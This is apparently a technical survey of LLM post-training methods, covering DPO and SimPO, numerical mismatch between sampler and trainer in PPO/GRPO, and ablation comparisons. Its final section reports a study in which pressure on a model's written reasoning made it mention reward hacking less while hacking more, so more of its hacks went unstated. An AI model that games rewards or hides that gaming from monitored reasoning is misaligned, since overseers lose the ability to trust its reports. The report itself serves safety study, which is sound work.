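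At the same $\beta$, the length penalty shortened answers without significantly changing GPT-4 win rates. The benefit was larger when the models compared wrote answers of similar length. A weak KL constraint (low $\beta$) with a length penalty then had a win rate nearly 20% higher in dialogue, and nearly 15% higher in summaries, than a strong KL constraint alone. This suggests that raising $\beta$ is a poor way to control length, because it also restricts useful changes.

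### Dropping the reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over tokens and also remove the reference policy:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, a_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Here $a_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in response $y$, and the margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount. Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability. With DPO, nearly half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the opposite order by average log-probability. The argument for matching reward to generation fits beam search, which looks for likely sequences, better than ordinary sampling, which does not rank whole responses.

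Removing the reference policy changes the theory more than the averaging does. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the same derivation without a reference policy corresponds to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ now weights the entropy. If a fluent answer and a garbled one have the same reward, this policy gives them the same probability, whereas the RLHF optimum would favour the fluent one. The averaging and the margin do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

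Without a reference policy, averaging is essential in practice. In the 2024 tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, the length-controlled win rate was 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. Removing averaging from SimPO lowered its rate to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive text, while removing only the margin lowered it to 16.8%. DPO's reference policy already offsets the lower log-probability of long text, so these ablations don't show that DPO needs averaging. SimPO outperformed DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points across the four main setups. DPO with the length penalty of Park and colleagues beat plain DPO in three of the four, by at most 2.3 points.

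Whether SimPO is better can depend on the correction for length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports these results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 37.7% | 44.0% | 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
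| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |

DPO does better than SimPO on the raw measure for both models, but SimPO does better after the correction. Choosing between them therefore requires judging whether DPO's extra length is useful.

Tests with checkable answers avoid that problem. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school arithmetic, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%, but Li gives no measure of variation between seeds for these figures. Li's main settings list a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a SimPO margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5. If SimPO ran with a $\beta$ of 0.1, even a gap of 0.5 in average log-probability would contribute only 0.05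 toward the margin, so the smaller model's result may reflect poor tuning.

SimPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which limits how far the policy can exploit the lack of a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün instead trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with fresh samples and a learned reward model, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three model sizes over-optimized the reward. Lower rates stabilized the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve on its starting point. Each configuration had only one seed. On the smallest model, a stable run did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the stability probably came from the low learning rate.

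### DPO's implicit reward compared with a reward model

In theory, DPO's implicit reward can represent the same preferences as an explicit reward model. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and explicit reward models on the same summary comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. The explicit reward models reached validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The DPO models were less accurate at all three sizes, and this held across four seeds.

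Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons, which they did not test separately. The reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains $\beta$, which they set to 0.05. Finally, a reward model can change its score through one linear layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At that $\beta$, a one-point lead in DPO's reward requires a gap of 20 between the two summaries' log-ratios. If the change is confined to one 30-token summary, each token's log-probability has to move by 0.67 on average.

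The validation data may have widened the gap, since they compare summaries from 241 pairs of models, while the training data cover 47. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that DPO's implicit reward fits its training data about as well as an explicit reward model but generalizes less well, especially when the validation data differ from the training data.

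The lower accuracy of DPO's implicit reward does not prove that DPO produces a worse policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats reward accuracy and policy quality as related but distinct questions. Accuracy matters most directly when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new comparisons for another round of DPO, because labeling errors then become training data. Lin and colleagues recommend an explicit reward model for that purpose.

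## When the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities

Unlike DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, PPO and GRPO learn from fresh samples. Their gradients are correct only if those samples come from the policy whose probabilities the update uses.

Leaving dropout on is the simplest way to break this condition. Suppose its randomness gives a token a probability of 0.40 in the pass that records the old probabilities and 0.50 in the next one. The token's ratio is then 1.25 before any update, already beyond the usual clipping limit of 1.2. Dropout noise also enters the log-ratio to the reference policy, which makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in PPO and, for consistency, in supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. Turning it off removes this mismatch completely, but other mismatches are harder to remove.

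### One set of weights in two programs

Most systems generate responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training framework, such as FSDP or Megatron. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM and FSDP on identical weights and found tokens with a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. Differences this large are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in log-probability in an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, but the largest differences were near 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

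The differences come from rounding. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a program rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list several factors that change the order or the arithmetic, including the number of GPUs that share a layer, operations that one program merges and the other does not, and the GPU model.

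Even a single inference engine can compute different probabilities for the same text from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. The engine groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The usual explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply here because the calculations in question don't depend on that order.

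### How errors add up over a response

If the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did, the product of the token ratios after 1,000 tokens is $1.001^{1000} = 2.72$. The product is 1.05 for a 53-token summary and about 480 million for a 20,000-token reasoning trace.

Random errors partly cancel, so they grow with the square root of the number of tokens, while steady errors grow in proportion to it. If the error at each token is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000} = 0.032$ after 1,000 tokens, so the ratio is typically within about 3% of 1.

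Random errors cannot cancel entirely, though. Let $q$ be the sampler's distribution and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/q)$ over the sampler's responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(q, \pi_\theta)$, which is always negative when the two differ. Thinking Machines Lab recorded a KL of about 0.001 between sampler and trainer in one training run. At 0.001 per token, a 4,000-token response has an average log-ratio of −4, so the trainer typically gives it less than 2% of the probability that the sampler did. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports measurements on two models in which the largest gap within a response grows with its length.

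### Temperature and top-p on one side only

Sampling settings can create a much larger mismatch than rounding does. Temperature divides a network's raw scores before they become probabilities. If the trainer, at a temperature of 1, gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a sampler at 0.7 gives them 0.879 and 0.121. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying each sample's contribution by its importance weight, $\pi_\theta/q$, which is 0.91 for the first token and 1.65 for the second. The correction works because the sampler can still produce both tokens.

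Top-p sampling cuts off rare tokens, and no weight can correct for that. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then rescales them. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and a total of 0.95, the sampler uses 0.632 and 0.368 and never picks the third token. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y)\right] = \sum_{y:\, q(y) > 0} \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y)$$

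This equals the average under the trainer's policy only if the sampler can produce everything the policy can. Here the third token is missing from the sum, and the weights average 0.95 instead of 1. If that token leads to the only right answer, that answer never appears in the training samples. For whole responses, the average weight is the probability that the trainer's policy would write a response without choosing any token the sampler cuts off. If the sampler cuts off 1% of the probability at each position, the average weight is about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens.

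Sampling without a cut-off solves the problem. Applying the same cut-off in the trainer also solves it, but training then optimizes the truncated policy. Either way, the trainer needs the probabilities the sampler drew from, and Yao, Liu and colleagues had to patch their version of vLLM to return them.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out two further problems. Converting sampled tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, so the sampler should pass token IDs to the trainer. Filtering responses by reward, or postponing long ones, also makes the batch unrepresentative of the sampler's output.

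### Why a small mismatch can ruin a run

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Over another sampler's responses it does not:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q, \pi_\theta)$$

In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, the trainer assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, and the correct average gradient is 0.25. Suppose the sampler produces the better answer 55% of the time. The table shows the average gradient for three baselines, with no correction and with two remedies.

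| Baseline | No correction | Exact importance weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |
| 10 | −0.225 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |

A baseline of 10 was merely noisy when the samples came from the right policy. Now it reverses the average gradient.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls the extra term drift. When the average advantage is positive, drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler, regardless of which answers earned the reward. This would be harmless if the sampler stayed fixed, because the trainer would catch up with it. But the system copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler after each update. If rounding always raises the sampler's $\theta$ by 0.2, which gives the 55% above, the sampler stays 0.2 ahead of the trainer after every copy. With a constant reward of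 1 and no baseline, the policy moves toward always giving the same answer, even though neither answer is better.

Subtracting the group mean in GRPO reduces drift but does not remove it. Advantages average to zero over a prompt's responses, but not at every point within a response. They are positive on average after a promising beginning, which moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's, and negative on average after a mistake, which moves them away.

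*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides evidence that numerical mismatch alone can make training collapse. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine designed to reproduce the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in runs that were otherwise the same, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one update per batch. The reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, but rose to 0.534 with VeXact. Thinking Machines Lab also saw an uncorrected run collapse at around step 318, while a run with identical sampler and trainer probabilities trained smoothly.

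These experiments used automatic checkers. In RLHF on short summaries, errors have fewer tokens over which to accumulate, and the KL penalty would limit some of the drift, so the same mismatch should do less damage.

### What importance weights repair

An exact importance weight multiplies the gradient from a response by $\pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$. This makes the average gradient correct for the trainer's policy, but it can add a lot of noise. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the sampler gives it 0.001. The sampler picks the token about once in 1,000 tries, and each time it gets a weight of 100. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, which reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 2, the token's average contribution falls to 2% of what it should be. Masking goes further and drops any sample whose weight exceeds the limit.

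Developers must also choose between one weight for the whole response and a separate weight for each token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole responses. When the ratios are close enough to 1 that their product is also near 1, ignoring the other tokens' ratios introduces little error. The approximation fails in the example with a steady 0.1% error, where the correct weight for the response is 2.72 but each token's weight is only 1.001.

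*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) compared these choices on 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy when trained on these problems. The paper tested this in two codebases, verl and Oat. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% and 84% before it collapsed. Truncated token weights delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Masked weights for whole responses were the only correction that kept training stable. Accuracy reached 95%, but learning was slow because the weights were noisy.

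Corrections also matter less when the mismatch is small. Yao, Liu and colleagues report that truncated weights helped a 32-billion-parameter model but made no consistent difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch. Without truncation, the weights could make training crash.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. This cap had the highest average score among the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models and five mathematics benchmarks.

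### Which old probability to divide by

In many codebases, the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO does not correct the mismatch, because the trainer recomputes the old probabilities of the sampled tokens. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides the difference between the trainer and the sampler. If the trainer uses the sampler's probabilities instead, the ratio compares the right policies, but it differs from 1 before the first update, and PPO's clip can remove tokens from the update because of rounding errors.

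Neither option was stable in the GRPO experiments with VeXact. The matched engine held a training reward of about 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered partly, and later dropped almost to zero. With the sampler's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. The recomputed KL looked normal during the first decline, so monitoring it alone would have missed the problem.

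A combination of two corrections came closest to the matched engine. It kept the recomputed ratio for PPO's clip and multiplied each token's loss by a second, truncated weight to correct for the difference between the engines. It also rejected whole responses on which the engines disagreed too much. This combination discards data, and its thresholds are hard to choose without a matched run for comparison.

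### Removing drift without weights

Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin propose, subtracts the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the sampler from each token's gradient. In the two-answer example, the gradients for the better and worse answers change from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.45 and −0.55. Their average is now zero under the sampler, which picks the better answer 55% of the time, so the baseline no longer matters. The result, 0.2475, is still slightly wrong because it measures how answers and rewards are related under the sampler's probabilities rather than the trainer's. Score centering removes the drift and leaves this smaller bias, without the extreme values that importance weights can take.

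*Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that full score centering is equivalent to computing the loss with the sampler's raw token scores while sending the gradient through the trainer's own network. Storing scores for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes for a large batch of long responses, so Marek and Ryabinin store only the scores of the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer. This matched the full version in their tests.

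Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe by running the sampler at lower numerical precision than the trainer. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-bit floating-point sampler, training needed no correction and reached 58% accuracy on mathematics problems. When the sampler's cache of earlier tokens was stored in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated weights 51%. With the coarsest sampler, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%. Score centering clearly outperformed truncated weights only at a level of mismatch that few developers would choose. Marek and Ryabinin argue that these short runs stand in for long ones, in which a milder mismatch has more time to accumulate.

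Training optimizes the policy as the trainer computes it, but users receive the policy as the inference engine computes it. The weights that are best for one may not be best for the other, a problem Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Correcting the gradient can't close this gap because the objective itself has changed, even if only slightly. The only way to remove it is to make the two programs compute the same probabilities.

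### Finer numbers

Raising the precision of the output layer can bring the sampler's and trainer's probabilities closer together with little extra compute. MiniMax did this for MiniMax-M1, using 32-bit numbers in the layer that turns the network's internal state into token scores. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the change narrowed the gap without closing it, and Qi and colleagues report that it did not prevent collapse. A gap remains because the internal states that reach this layer already differ between the sampler and the trainer.

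Qi and colleagues instead replace BF16 with FP16, an older format of the same size, throughout training and generation.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the fraction | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

In FP16, both sums in the earlier example give 258. But FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero. Training code avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. Range matters most in pretraining, because the typical size of a model's numbers is already settled by the time reinforcement learning starts.

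FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On the test set described above, even the plain policy gradient with uncapped weights trained stably, and accuracy reached 99%. On AIME 2024, FP16 training reached 39%, compared with 34% for the best BF16 correction. The gain most likely comes from closer agreement between the sampler and the trainer during training, since FP16 does not seem to make the model itself better at mathematics. Before training, the same model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit precision.

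The choice of algorithm made little difference once the sampler and the trainer both used FP16. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* similarly found that stable runs from the same base model reached similar final performance. If this holds generally, some published differences between algorithms reflect how well each one tolerates rounding errors.

FP16 approximately restores the assumption that the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities. It does not correct for samples drawn from an older policy, and values in very large models may exceed its range. The ablation shows that the trainer's format is not the only cause of the instability. BF16 training became stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, although generation then took nearly three times as long.

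### Identical arithmetic

Deterministic kernels, low-level GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, can exactly restore the assumption that the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. With matching changes in the trainer, the KL between sampler and trainer was zero throughout a training run. Generating 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the developers had barely optimized the code.

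Even with fixed kernels, the sampler and the trainer can compute different probabilities if they divide work among GPUs differently. For example, a trainer may split each long response into parts according to its final length, which is not available during sampling. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents UniMatch, a system that avoids the additions across GPUs that cause such differences. It makes the probabilities identical while letting each engine divide the work in its own way, and the paper reports that it runs as fast as the unmodified engines. If other groups can reproduce this, the main argument for tolerating numerical mismatch, that removing it slows the engines down, will no longer hold.

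### Expert routing

In mixture-of-experts models, rounding errors can also change which parts of the model process a token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If an expert scoring 0.3001 gets the last place over one scoring 0.3000, a rounding error of 0.0002 can reverse their order. The token then passes through a different network, which can greatly change the computed probability. Higher numerical precision makes such reversals rarer but cannot rule them out.

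Routing replay addresses this directly. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one version, Rollout Routing Replay, in which the inference engine records which experts it used and the trainer uses the same ones. This removes the jump and leaves ordinary rounding errors. The Qwen team lists routing replay among the techniques that stabilized its training.

Routing replay makes the trainer match the sampler exactly only in the choice of experts, and only for fresh samples. After an update, the router might choose different experts for the same token. The trainer then computes probabilities with the new weights and the old routing, so they are not quite the current policy's probabilities. This makes training more stable but introduces bias.

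### Old samples

In large systems, the sampler's weights are often several updates older than the trainer's, because some responses take minutes and others take hours. The sampler and trainer then compute different probabilities even if their arithmetic is identical.

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources of error with one extra pass of the trainer at the sampler's weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

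$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

The model was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained on Countdown for 40 steps. With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token. With a sampler that kept its initial weights, the lag grew by two orders of magnitude. The table gives test accuracy after training, which was 8.2% before training.

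| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Reference run with fresh, matched samples | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Score centering fully repairs a small, constant error but does poorly when the policy has moved far, because the link between answers and rewards then differs under the old policy. Importance weights help with that, but no correction came close to training on fresh samples. The test set had only 64 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

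Importance weights also stop working when they become too uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size. As a share of the batch, it equals 1 divided by the average squared weight when the weights average 1. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which the weighted run began to depart from training on fresh samples. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the current model parameters to the sampler whenever the share drops below one half. This prevented collapses that their other corrections had not.

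PPO's clip gives mixed results on old samples, again because of the choice of old probability. The clip kept training stable in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, but accuracy fell to zero in those of Li, Zhou and Lan. Li, Zhou and Lan computed the old probability with the trainer's weights just before each batch, so the clipped ratio did not include how far the trainer had already moved from the sampler.

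Discarding samples is the bluntest remedy. *s$^3$* (2026), a system for training groups of cooperating agents, accepts responses at most four updates old, masks tokens with extreme weights, and uses score centering to remove the drift that masking leaves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops a response if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. It measures this distance with the probabilities that the inference engine returned, so the rule catches numerical errors as well as lag. According to the report, this rule stabilized some runs that would otherwise have been unstable. However, it keeps equally distant responses with positive advantages, so the remaining advantages average above zero, which by the drift argument pulls the policy toward the sampler.

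A lower learning rate also helps, because lag depends on how far each update moves the policy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats all of the mismatch as an optimization problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule to fix it. In its experiments, truncated and masked weights sometimes only postponed the collapse. Qi and colleagues also noticed that the mismatch grew before every collapse, which is consistent with unstable training worsening the mismatch. But the VeXact runs became stable when only the arithmetic changed, so mismatch is also a cause of instability. Smaller steps slow the feedback between the two programs, and identical arithmetic removes the numerical error that starts it.

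## What side-by-side tests show about the size of these effects

Most experiments so far change one detail on one model, each with its own data and code, so their gains are hard to rank. Two studies from 2025 vary many details within a single setup. Both train models without a KL penalty, on problems with automatic checkers. They cover ratio clipping, the length divisor, the spread of scores and the mismatch between sampler and trainer, but not reward whitening, squashed reward-model scores, the placement of the KL term or DPO.

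### One technique at a time on Qwen3

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* starts from the PPO loss without a value network and tests techniques separately. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned, already post-trained version. The training sets contain 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, and each batch has eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The paper measures accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and its published configuration lists one random seed.

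| Technique | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it could lower accuracy |
| Dividing by the group's total tokens instead of each response's length | Base models | Aligned models, which usually did better with the per-response mean |
| Dropping the division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
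| Filtering out truncated responses | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

Base models did best when rewards were normalized by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. Combining this normalization with the token-level loss gave base models higher accuracy than GRPO or the full *DAPO* recipe, which uses several more techniques. Aligned models improved by only about two points in the baseline runs, which leaves little room for any technique to show a benefit.

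### Separating the final level from the speed

A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a method that learns faster from one that ends up higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems after the run has used compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises.

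Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They first changed one choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, using about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave performance ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

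| Choice | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Truncated importance weights instead of *DAPO*'s clipping | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower learning |
| Dividing by the group's total tokens instead of each response's length | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the prompt's | Similar performance | Similar ceiling |
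| Leaving out prompts whose responses all score the same | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |

The two columns differ because the details interact. The previous section described 32-bit output layers and truncated weights as remedies for the same mismatch. If either remedy is enough, adding it to a baseline with neither will help a lot, while removing it from a recipe with both will change almost nothing. Neither result alone measures the size of the effect. But removing the 32-bit layer from ScaleRL did lower performance in a larger mixture-of-experts model, so the layer is not always redundant.

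The fitted $B$ was 1.77 with *DAPO*'s clipping and 2.01 for ScaleRL. If both runs had the same midpoint, the run with *DAPO*'s clipping would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain. ScaleRL's saving is useful, but much smaller than the first round suggested.

Stability accounts for part of the first round's results, because a method's final level often depends on when its training breaks down. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses hit the length limit. Changing the clipping limit let a run continue to about 5,000 GPU-hours, the 32-bit output layer to about 6,000, and truncated weights to about 7,000. ScaleRL ran for 100,000 GPU-hours.

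Larger batches and longer responses raised the ceiling even within the full recipe. Both slowed learning at first, so they would have looked worse in a short test. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and another has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,000. With $R_0 = 0$ and $B = 2$, the first leads by 0.416 to 0.305 after 2,000 hours. The curves cross at about 4,000 hours, and after 16,000 the second leads by 0.601 to 0.518.

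### How well short runs predict a ceiling

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of ScaleRL's longest run had a ceiling of 0.645, and results from the next 50,000 GPU-hours followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

Ceilings estimated from short runs are less reliable. Near its midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line in $\log C$ with slope $(A - R_0)B/4$. Fitting a line gives only two numbers, but the curve has three unknowns, $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, so data from a run that ends there cannot distinguish a higher ceiling from faster learning.

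*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most compute budgets. It also tests a simpler law in which performance rises in proportion to $\log C$ and has no ceiling. Both laws fitted the data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable on mathematics but varied more on coding and planning. The evidence that an implementation detail raises the ceiling is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves results at a given budget, unless the runs are long enough to level off.

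### A clipping limit that helps one model and hurts another

Raising PPO's upper clipping limit can help or hurt depending on the model. In *Part I*, raising it from 1.2 to 1.28 improved the aligned Qwen3 models and slowed their loss of entropy. It barely affected entropy in the base versions and could reduce their accuracy. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 1.32, the highest limit tested, while the 8-billion-parameter one did best at 1.28.

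According to the paper, raising the limit made little difference because clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models. At a limit of 1.2, clipping mainly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. At 1.28, it mainly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

The low clipping rate can explain why base models did not benefit, but not why they got worse. With one seed, the decline may be noise. Clipping may still have mattered, since Chen and colleagues saw consistent changes in entropy when it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. *DAPO* gained two points from the same clipping change on a 32-billion-parameter base model, so the difference between base and aligned models cannot be a general rule.

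### Why ablations disagree

Comparing single runs can easily produce a false winner. Gupta and Joshi describe training against an automated judge in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed. If two identical methods each collapse in half of their runs, a comparison of one run from each has a 50% chance of showing one succeed and the other collapse. Small test sets add noise. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

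Results from one model family may not carry over to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Contamination may contribute to this difference, since a related Qwen model had memorized much of MATH-500. Khatri and colleagues reduce the risk of tuning to a public benchmark by measuring progress on problems held out from their training set, but the model may still have seen similar problems in pretraining.

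A badly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Khatri and colleagues found that *DAPO*'s clipping is sensitive to the chosen limit, while truncated weights work over a wide range of caps. They acknowledge that a carefully tuned *DAPO* can reach a similar performance ceiling. The main advantage of truncated weights may therefore be that they need less tuning.

The learning rate can confound comparisons in the same way. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch makes steps larger as rewards become more uniform. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half of the responses are correct and about 0.1 when 99% are, so the same raw advantages produce a step about five times as large in the second case. *Part I* attributes instability on easy problems to this effect. Dropping the division helped there, but all the runs used the same learning rate, and a lower one might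 have helped too.

Some studies seem to contradict each other only because they use different names for the same method. *Part I* calls its preferred divisor for base models "token-level" and Khatri and colleagues call theirs a "prompt average", but both printed formulas divide by the total number of tokens in one prompt's responses. Khatri and colleagues use "token average" for dividing by all the tokens in a batch, which did worse in their test.

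### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

These studies measure the effect of an implementation detail by accuracy or reward, but some harmful changes are hard to see in either. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

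During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the drop.

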